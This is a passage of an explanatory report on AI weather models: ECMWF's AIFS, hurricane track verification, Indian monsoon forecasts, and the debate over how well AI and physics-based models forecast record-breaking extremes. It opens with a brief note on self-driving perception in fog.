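For fog, a verifier could use the formula for I and let β vary between 0 and 0.03, so that a single number describes the whole set. Such a proof would cover evenly spread fog but not drifting banks or droplets on the lens. Where no proof about recognition is possible, engineers can still require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it detects objects reliably. With half a second of delay and hard braking on a dry road, a car that can detect objects 50 metres ahead could travel at up to about 52 miles per hour, and one limited to 25 metres at up to about 35. Those speeds are safe only if the car estimates its detection range correctly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect in time that its range had fallen.

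## AI forecasts in daily use at weather centres

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, so they can measure an AI model's accuracy far more directly than researchers can measure a robotaxi's safety. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, has published detailed results. It began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) daily on February 25, 2025. On July 1 it added a version that makes ensemble forecasts, which are sets of forecasts for the same period that together show how uncertain the outcome is.

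AIFS is an AI weather model that has learned from past states of the atmosphere to predict later ones. ECMWF runs it alongside its older Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a physics-based model that computes the atmosphere's future state from the equations of motion and heat.

### From observations to a 15-day forecast

Both systems start from the same initial state, an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure all over the globe at one moment. ECMWF makes this estimate by correcting a short earlier forecast with about 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. It needs the forecast because the observations leave large gaps. Each source counts according to its reliability, as it does when a camera is combined with radar.

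AIFS then makes its forecast in four steps:

1. Software converts the initial state from the IFS grid, with points about 9 kilometres apart, to a coarser grid of about 30 kilometres.
2. The model takes this state and the one from six hours earlier, and condenses them onto a still coarser internal grid.
3. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, calculates how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours. The model converts the result back to the 30-kilometre grid.
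4. The predicted state becomes the input for the next six hours. Sixty repetitions produce a 15-day forecast.

None of these steps solves a physics equation. ECMWF trained the model mainly on ERA5, its reconstruction of past global weather, to predict later states from earlier ones. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on recent initial states from daily operations. ERA5 comes from a 2016 version of IFS, so the AI model learned largely from a physics-based model's reconstruction of the weather.

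### Training for the average and training an ensemble

The first version, AIFS Single, makes one forecast at a time. ECMWF trained it to minimise the mean squared error, which favours forecasts that lie between the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring a town either 20 millimetres of rain or none, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 0 or 400, which averages 200. A forecast of 10 has a squared error of 100 either way, so the model learns to predict 10, an amount that will not fall. Across a whole map, this averaging blurs fronts and makes the forecast storms too weak.

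The blurring is worse for an ensemble, because it makes the forecasts too similar to one another and so understates the uncertainty. According to Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the ensemble version avoids this in two ways. It adds random numbers inside the network at each step, so that every run turns out differently. And ECMWF trained it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole set of forecasts together. For forecasts x₁, x₂ and so on, and an outcome y,

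CRPS = mean of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × mean of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between the forecasts themselves, over all pairs, including each forecast paired with itself. A lower score is better. For a single forecast the second term is zero, and the CRPS is simply the size of the error. The storm example gives these scores for ensembles of two forecasts:

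| Forecasts (mm) | CRPS if 20 mm falls | CRPS if none falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 and 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 and 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An ensemble scores best when its forecasts match the real possibilities, and the score penalises hedging, overconfidence and exaggerated uncertainty equally. ECMWF used a variant of this score that corrects for the small number of forecasts in each training step, then switched in 2026 to one that works at several spatial scales.

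Like average-case error, a good average CRPS can hide bad forecasts on the few days that matter most.

### Accuracy, speed and energy

| Version | Accuracy compared with physics-based forecasts | Speed and energy |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single, February 2025 | Up to 20% better on many measures | About 1,000 times less energy per forecast |
| AIFS ENS (the ensemble), July 2025 | Up to 20% better on many measures | More than 10 times faster, with about 1,000 times less energy |
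| Version 2 of both, May 2026 | Errors in wave height about 10% lower (AIFS Single) | No new figures in the announcement |

The launch figures, from ECMWF (2025) and its announcement of the ensemble, describe the best results. A review of the first year in ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) gives a typical error reduction of 5% to 15% for forecasts several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. That is a large gain for this field, and ECMWF already leads most other centres in forecasting the upper atmosphere. However, Lang and Magnusson found the physics-based ensemble more accurate than AIFS for wind near the ground, although ECMWF's advisory committee later judged AIFS ahead on this measure, especially over Europe.

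The energy figure covers only the forecast itself. It excludes training and the work of producing the initial state, which AIFS still needs. Running the forecast does still save energy. One graphics processor can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, which makes much larger ensembles feasible.

A single accuracy score can mislead. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 of AIFS Single blurs the weather less but scores slightly worse on some standard measures. A sharp band of rain forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the model predicted rain and one where the rain fell, while a blurred forecast is penalised less. ECMWF considers the sharper forecast more useful.

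Most of these are gains in average accuracy. AIFS also made fewer large errors in temperature near the ground, particularly in calm winter weather, and this is the result closest to robustness. Avoiding large errors matters more to someone gritting roads than a slightly better average. But calm winter weather is common, so this result doesn't show how well the model performs in conditions absent from its training data.

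### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) provides a more independent test because it verifies every model against the same storms. It measures track error, the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's centre. It also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a simple baseline. The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. If the baseline's error is 300 nautical miles and the forecast's is 90, the skill is 70%.

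The 2025 season was the first in which the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in real-time operations. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts beat every model except the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The ensemble average also excelled in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The Atlantic results cover 240 official forecasts but only 13 storms, and the DeepMind comparison leaves out the first two storms because the model wasn't yet available.

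News coverage made the gap look wider. TechSpot reported a preliminary calculation by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami that put the average five-day error at 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the Global Forecast System, the main American physics-based model. That model was among the year's least skilful. NHC's own five-day forecasts had an average error of 162 nautical miles, though for a somewhat different set of forecasts.

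DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. By September 6, its track errors were up to 30% lower than NHC's for five-day forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The article used data from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. These figures are unofficial and cover only part of the season. NHC published its verification of the 2025 season in March 2026.

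A more accurate forecast isn't always more useful, because officials deciding on an evacuation also need one that doesn't reverse itself every six hours. NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to provide this consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts swung back and forth from one run to the next while NHC's moved steadily east. Such swings may not be typical of AI models, since ECMWF's advisory committee found machine-learning forecasts less jumpy than physics-based ones.

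A hurricane's strength is harder to predict than its track. In 2026 DeepMind's model only matched NHC on strength, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Its coarse grid may explain part of this, since the strongest winds occupy a narrow ring around the eye. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model also works at 28 kilometres, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that nobody fully understands how it does so well at that resolution. One important difference is that DeepMind also trained its model on expert records of nearly 5,000 storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut its intensity error to a third in tests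 on 2025 storms, but the correction so far applies only to the single forecast.

DeepMind claims, based on storms from 2023 and 2024, that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2026 it increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, and the model represents that chance correctly, an ensemble of 50 will contain no such case about 61% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about ten. A larger ensemble doesn't help if the model wrongly assigns the event zero probability.

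Forecasting a storm's sudden strengthening is the closest thing in these records to a test of robustness, because such strengthening is rare and dangerous. In 2025, NHC's forecasters predicted it better than the models available to them did, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. DeepMind says its model helped NHC forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it hit Jamaica that October. Forecasters can outperform the models and still benefit from DeepMind's, because they see its output before issuing their own forecasts. For the same reason, the official forecasts don't show how well people would do without AI.

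### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers in 13 states with AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks in advance. Farmers without irrigation have to time sowing to the rains. Seedlings die if a dry spell follows early sowing, and late sowing shortens the growing season. The forecasts combined AIFS, Google's NeuralGCM (a model that is part physics and part machine learning) and 125 years of Indian rainfall records.

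The monsoon began early that year and then stalled for about 20 days on its way north. The ministry says the forecasts identified the pause. This is encouraging because the early start could easily have led farmers further north to sow too soon, but the evidence comes from a single event.

Less is known about the effect on farmers. In the ministry's telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of respondents said they had changed their decisions about preparing land, sowing or choosing crops and supplies. The surveys relied on farmers' own accounts and had no comparison group, so they can't show whether harvests or incomes rose. An earlier randomised trial in Telangana by Fiona Burlig and colleagues provides stronger evidence that farmers act on such forecasts. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received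 good news spent more on their crops. The trial used a different forecast, so it supports the idea behind the programme but doesn't show whether the AI models are accurate.

### Dependence on satellites and physics-based initial states

AIFS uses observations only through the initial state, so any weakness in them affects its forecasts. Most of the observations come from satellites, which matter most over the oceans, where there are few other instruments. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced, with only days' notice, that it would stop sharing microwave data that hurricane forecasters use to see a storm's structure beneath its clouds. A better AI model could not have replaced this data. The department later reversed the decision.

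Improvements to the initial state can also cause problems for AI models. ECMWF upgraded IFS on May 12, 2026, with a new treatment of the ocean and sea ice, among other changes. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) tested beforehand how five AI models would respond, starting each from both the old and the new initial states for the period from January 21 to March 20. The upgrade made the physics-based forecasts more accurate but helped none of the AI models overall.

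| Model | Developer | Fine-tuned | Effect of the new initial states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | No | Neutral |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | No | Neutral |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Yes | Less accurate |
| Aurora | Microsoft | Yes | Less accurate |
| AIFS v1.1 | ECMWF | Yes | Less accurate |

This is a case of distribution shift. Suppose the old initial states were always 1°C too cold over sea ice, and a model learned to add 1°C there. If an upgrade removes the cold bias, the model still adds 1°C, and its forecast becomes too warm. In the real test, GraphCast became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia.

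Fine-tuning had made the three affected models more accurate in ordinary use but also more sensitive to the change. Developers of image classifiers face a similar trade-off, and often give up some ordinary accuracy for robustness. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when the first AIFS started from the new states.

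ECMWF responded by training version 2 partly on five months of initial states from a prototype of the upgrade. Ending the training with those months alone didn't work well, because the model either fitted them too closely or learned too little. Mixing them with older data reversed most of the loss in accuracy, but Arctic temperature errors, measured against each system's own initial states, were still up to 30% higher than before the upgrade. The five months included only one month of northern winter, which probably explains why the model hadn't learned the new behaviour of snow on sea ice. Measured against observations, the AIFS ensemble still generally beat IFS in the Arctic.

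### Coarse detail and changing faults

AIFS misses small, intense events because it stores one value for each area about 30 kilometres across. Suppose a storm drops 400 millimetres on a valley of 10 by 10 kilometres and 50 millimetres on the rest of a 30-by-30-kilometre area. The average is 89 millimetres, so even a perfect forecast on that grid would show only 89 millimetres for the valley. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought as much as 446 millimetres in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underpredicted the peak, AIFS by more. AIFS also produces output only every six hours, which is not often enough to time a thunderstorm.

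Other faults occur only in learned models. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes false rain that the model repeatedly forecast at the same points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The excess was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. ECMWF traced the fault to training that had put too much weight on soil moisture, cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The new model was no more accurate overall, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault or its repair.

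Forecasters can work around a model's faults, but they need time to learn them. ECMWF introduced AIFS Single in February 2025 and replaced it with a new version that summer and again in May 2026. Neither of the first two versions ran for a full year, so no forecaster saw either through all four seasons. Physics-based models also change, but IFS had gone 18 months without a major upgrade. Its developers can usually say which process they altered, whereas retraining an AI model can change its behaviour anywhere.

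Fast computing offers a partial remedy, because a centre could rerun a past year with the new version and show forecasters how it would have handled familiar storms. At under a minute per forecast, a year of daily forecasts would take about six hours on one processor. The test is fair only for years that the model didn't see in training, and very few are left for version 2 of the ensemble, whose training included data up to 2024.

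### Checks before use, and the need for a fallback

Weather centres rely on staged testing because they can't prove that a model will handle every state of the atmosphere. ECMWF first runs scientific and technical tests, then runs the new system in real time beside the old one, and finally gives users test data before the switch. In its implementation notes for version 2, ECMWF told users to disregard test data from before April 14, 2026. This left them four weeks of representative forecasts, all from the same season.

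During testing, ECMWF scores the new version against both initial states and direct observations, which can give different results. When Lang and Magnusson compared AIFS and IFS against IFS's own initial states, AIFS looked less accurate for the first days of a forecast, but the disadvantage disappeared when they used observations. Checking only against a centre's own initial states would favour the model that produced them.

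Wallace Hogsett, science and operations officer at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), said in a National Weather Service interview that the centre and its partners tested the new AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then treated the models as guidance to weigh against other evidence.

Physics-based systems still run alongside AI models because they produce the initial states, offer finer detail and represent the ocean more fully. They also give forecasters a second forecast with different weaknesses, which matters most in conditions unlike the past. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) reports that AI models trained on ERA5 respond in diverse and mostly unreliable ways when researchers uniformly raise the ocean's temperature. This climate-model test is much harsher than forecasting tomorrow's weather, but it suggests that good daily scores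 don't guarantee sensible behaviour far from the training data.

Forecasters can use IFS if AIFS fails, but AIFS is a weaker backup for IFS because it depends on ECMWF's initial state. If ECMWF can't produce one, AIFS can only continue from an older state, and its forecast becomes less accurate with every missed update. The German, Canadian and American weather services now run their own AI models, which provide some backup. These are most useful when they start from another centre's initial state, because models that share an initial state also share its errors.

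## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

AI weather models now beat physics-based ones on most average scores, but warning services care most about unprecedented weather. Results for individual events are mixed. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than ECMWF's physics-based forecast on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

Zhongwei Zhang, a statistician at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), and three colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of a very large number of weather records. They posted *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) in August 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science Advances* in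 April 2026. It concludes that AI models have a systematic problem forecasting weather beyond the range of their training data. Four preprints, one of which lists Zhang as an author, soon disputed or qualified that conclusion.

### The test on records from 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells about 28 kilometres across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period on which most of the AI models had trained. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record. A mild January afternoon could therefore count as a heat record if it was warmer than every January reading in that cell from 1979 to 2017.

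This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

The researchers compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF makes with IFS. The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate than all three for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

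The AI models also predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a slight tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts for each place were softly capped near its most extreme training value. Their plausible explanation is that these models interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physics-based model are not limited by historical records.

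The result held in 2018 as well as 2020, and under a different definition of a record. It also held for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's operational initial states. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a statement from KIT (2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a perfect forecast can look too mild

Like AIFS Single, the three AI models each forecast a single value that tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. This value will be too low on record days even if no better forecast is possible.

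Suppose that, given everything known two days ahead, the temperature will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The local record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38 °C every time this situation occurs. For a threshold t, let z = (t − 38) / 2. The average shortfall on days above t is then

2 × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve beyond z. For 40 °C, z is 1 and the shortfall is 2 × 0.242 / 0.159, or about 3.1 °C.

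| Days included | Share of days | Average temperature | Forecast | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 38 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 38 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 7% | 41.9 °C | 38 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2% | 42.7 °C | 38 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 0.6% | 43.6 °C | 38 °C | 5.6 °C |

On the other 84% of days the forecast is about 0.6 °C too high, and over all days the errors cancel. The shortfall appears only because the table selects days by their observed temperature. The shortfall grows by a little under 1 °C for each extra degree, which is close to the straight line that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a cap.

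Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove more generally that, for any given state of knowledge, raising the threshold can never reduce the shortfall of an ideal forecast of the mean. Errors that grow with the threshold therefore don't establish whether a model can extrapolate.

This effect alone can't explain why HRES did better. If HRES drew one temperature at random from the same distribution each time, its forecasts on the days above 40 °C would also average 38 °C, which is 3.1 °C too low, and its typical error would be larger because of the added randomness. HRES must therefore have used better information about those days, predicted higher temperatures in general or been tested under easier conditions.

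### Which dataset counts as the truth

The test was probably easier for HRES than for the AI models, at least for temperature. Nobody knows the exact weather in every cell, so researchers treat a reconstruction as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and used two. They measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against its own initial states, but identified the records in ERA5 for both. A value may be a record in ERA5 partly because of an error in ERA5. For the heat and cold records identified this way, HRES's initial states were slightly less extreme than ERA5, so HRES had less extreme values to predict.

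Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, scoring every model against the same reference data, first ERA5 and then HRES's initial states. The table gives the root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight) for two-day-ahead forecasts of record-breaking events identified in ERA5.

| Records | Truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
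|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES's initial states | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES's initial states | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES's initial states | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, whether HRES or GraphCast forecasts better depends on the dataset used to score them. Under the original study's practice, HRES's heat error would be 0.87 °C and GraphCast's 1.42 °C. When both are scored against ERA5 alone, GraphCast is much more accurate. The repeat analysis is not an exact replication because it used a coarser grid of 1.5 degrees, about 170 kilometres at the equator.

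The results for wind were different. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, whichever dataset was used as the truth. This is the best remaining evidence for the original claim. But in cases where both an AI model and HRES predicted a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 and mixed results against HRES's initial states.

ERA5 and HRES's initial states often disagree about whether a record was broken. For 2022, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES's initial states. Only 317,268 appeared in both. They consider HRES's initial states more reliable because these come from a newer version of IFS, use more observations and have a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for ERA5. But those states may favour HRES's forecasts,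 which come from the same modelling system.

### Recalibrating a single forecast

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) asked how well forecasts can predict extremes once their systematic errors are corrected. For example, if temperatures have often reached 41 °C when a model forecast 38 °C, a forecaster who knows this can treat a 38 °C forecast as a warning sign of 41 °C.

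Their method turns each single-number forecast into a set of probabilities. For every place and lead time, it uses about 700 forecasts from 2020 and the weather that followed to estimate which outcomes tend to go with which forecasts. Its only constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to lower predicted temperatures. If the temperature passed 40 °C after 3 of 20 forecasts near 38 °C, a new forecast of 38 °C would give roughly a 15% chance of passing 40 °C.

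After this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable in the study, including rain and air pressure, and at every lead time. The models ranked almost the same on records as on ordinary weather. So the AI forecasts contained useful information about extremes, although the predicted values were too mild.

The main weakness is that the method learned its corrections from the same year it tested, including that year's records, which a forecaster working in real time couldn't do. The team checked this for Pangu-Weather and HRES by learning the corrections from 2018 and 2019 and applying them to 2020. The ranking largely held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the corrections generally lost more of their value at more extreme thresholds. Records have few precedents by definition, so corrections based on two years of forecasts are least dependable for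 the events that a warning service most needs to predict.

### Ensembles and heat records

An ensemble avoids the problem with forecasting a single number. In the example above, a good ensemble would have about 16% of its forecasts above 40 °C, which gives the record a 16% chance even though the average forecast is only 38 °C.

Wessel and colleagues tested how well two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction fitted to data from 2018 and 2019. The corrected version is the more realistic comparison because many weather services apply such corrections.

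They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none), averaged over all days. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives the record a 16% chance scores 0.133, while one who always rules it out scores 0.159.

| Heat records in 2022 | Brier score, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
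|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble, raw | Baseline | 39% to 45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 14% better | 9% to 16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11% to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9% to 17% |

The last column shows that, across all lead times, the raw physics-based ensemble gave no indication of about four in ten records. In London on July 19, 2022, for example, every forecast in that ensemble was still too low twelve hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. Over the whole year, the statistical correction removed this disadvantage but not the gap in Brier score, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted heat records too often.

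These figures use HRES's initial states as the truth. When ERA5 was used instead, the AI ensembles' advantage was inconsistent, and three days ahead they had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of the raw physics-based ensemble at three days and 19% better at three and a half. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. This check isn't fully independent, because HRES's initial states and ERA5 had both already used the stations' readings, but it depends least on a model's own version of the weather. In about half of the station records, the AI ensembles had no forecast as high as the station's reading. The physics-based ensemble had none in 62% to 63%.

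### Going further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues examined forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made up to ten days ahead by four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They used the records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds, then raised them in steps. Each step was a fraction of the standard deviation of that place's yearly extremes for the month, so a margin of 2 °C counted for more where those extremes varied less.

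The main score was a version of CRPS that evaluates forecasts only beyond the record. It replaces every forecast or outcome below the record with the record itself, then calculates CRPS as usual. For example, if the record is 40 °C and an ensemble has two forecasts, 39 °C and 41 °C, the 39 becomes 40 and the 41 stays the same.

- If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score compares 40 and 41 with 43, which gives 2.25.
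- If it reaches only 35 °C, the score compares 40 and 41 with 40, which gives 0.25, a small penalty for a false alarm.

Measured against ERA5, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record threshold two days ahead, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, the lead had shrunk to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. When the threshold was raised to two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the two-day lead grew to between 55% and 62%, which would not be expected of a model that could not forecast values beyond past records.

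That growth is only weak evidence of skill in forecasting extreme heat. Only 28 cases in the year were that far beyond the heat record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from the millions of cases without such heat, in which the AI ensembles raised fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 real cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The evidence of skill on the extremes themselves was stronger for cold. In the 203 cases more than two standard deviations beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's score was roughly half the physics-based ensemble's (lower is better).

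Wessel and colleagues found the opposite fault in the physics-based ensemble. Heat records happened 48% more often than it predicted. The two teams used different reference data, grids and definitions of a record, so whether the ensemble predicts too many or too few records depends on how it is tested. Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn that thresholds taken from ERA5 may favour models trained on ERA5. With HRES's initial states as the reference data, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the heat record itself, though most regained it at temperatures further above the record.

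The results were weakest for wind. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 16% to 19% at the record threshold, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. The coarse grid and twice-daily snapshots also leave out gusts and local peaks, which cause much of the damage in a storm.

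### Misses, false alarms and the decision to warn

To test why the studies disagreed, Tobias Biegert, Zhang and two colleagues compared 2022 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (October 2026). All four models gave single forecasts from the same initial states, and the team compared these with the same ground truth, changing only the score.

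- On days when a record fell, HRES generally had the lowest squared error, as in the original study.
- After recalibration, HRES was no longer consistently ahead.
- On a squared error weighted towards extremes, which also counts false alarms, HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times.

The study states that HRES's advantage on records appears to be specific to the first measure. This substantially qualifies the original claim, and it carries more weight because Zhang co-wrote the study. But the third measure has its own bias. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 41 °C has a penalty of 3 when the actual temperature is 39 °C, while a forecast of 39 °C has a penalty of 1 when the actual temperature is 41 °C. Most warning services would want the reverse, since a missed heatwave usually does more harm than an unnecessary alert.

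The figures below convert the published rates into counts per 1,000 actual records, because counts are easier to use. The counts are for a hypothetical service that warns whenever the forecast passes the old record, and they combine lead times from one to ten days.

| Records | Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| Heat | Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
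| Cold | HRES | 513 | 487 | 432 |
| Cold | Aurora | 353 | 647 | 101 |
| Wind | HRES | 377 | 623 | 617 |
| Wind | Aurora | 98 | 902 | 55 |

For heat, HRES catches 263 more records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record caught. A service that used these forecasts unadjusted should therefore prefer HRES if a missed heat record does it more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. Missed heat records could easily be harmful enough to justify using HRES for a hospital network preparing for dangerous heat, but might not be for a company that stops work at every alert.

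Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well their forecast values matched the weather that followed. A weather service can therefore improve its warnings by adjusting the threshold at which it issues them.

Reliable probabilities make the decision simpler. If preparing for a heatwave costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of damage, the service should prepare whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 10%. The 16% chance in the earlier example is therefore high enough, even though the single forecast of 38 °C would have suggested an ordinary hot day. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and each score in the dispute measures a different aspect of their accuracy.

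| Measure | Meaning for a warning service | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Error on record days | How far off the forecast was when it mattered most | False alarms |
| Score after recalibration | How useful the forecast could be once corrected | Whether the correction will work on future records |
| Brier score or CRPS beyond the record | How good the probabilities were over all days | Whether the gain came from real records or from quiet days |
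| Share of records above every forecast in the ensemble | How often the ensemble gave no hint | How often it gave a false one |
| Predicted number of records against actual number | Whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall | Whether the warnings came on the right days |

### Unfamiliar here or unfamiliar everywhere

The evidence on record heat forecasts is now fairly good. Two teams found that AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although using ERA5 as the truth weakened one team's result. Both teams tested only that year, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid. Results for wind are mixed, and neither team tested rain or hurricanes.

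Whether the models can extrapolate remains an open question, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on this ability. Britain had never recorded 40 °C before July 2022, but such temperatures were common in Spain, so a model trained on global data had many examples of them. A local record therefore tests whether a model can apply what it has learned from other places, which is easier than predicting weather that has never happened anywhere.

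Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet after removing tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from the training data, either worldwide or in one ocean basin, and then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong storms from any basin failed to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not extrapolated from weaker ones. Versions trained without strong storms from only one basin kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins.

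Later work fits this pattern. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of April 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study suggesting that models can forecast new events that resemble past extremes in other regions. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, also attributes such successes to learning from other regions. This should help models forecast a town's first 40 °C day, but it helps less with a storm stronger than any in the global record or heat beyond anything a similar climate has experienced.

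Nath and colleagues have proposed retraining models with chosen events withheld, which would extend the hurricane experiment to other kinds of weather. For example, a developer could remove the most severe heatwaves from every region with a similar climate, retrain the model and test its forecasts of them. The test also needs a control model, trained with the same amount of ordinary weather removed instead, to show whether any drop in skill comes from the missing extremes or from having less data. If the model fails, developers could try adding simulated extremes to its training data, one of the remedies Zhang and colleagues suggest.

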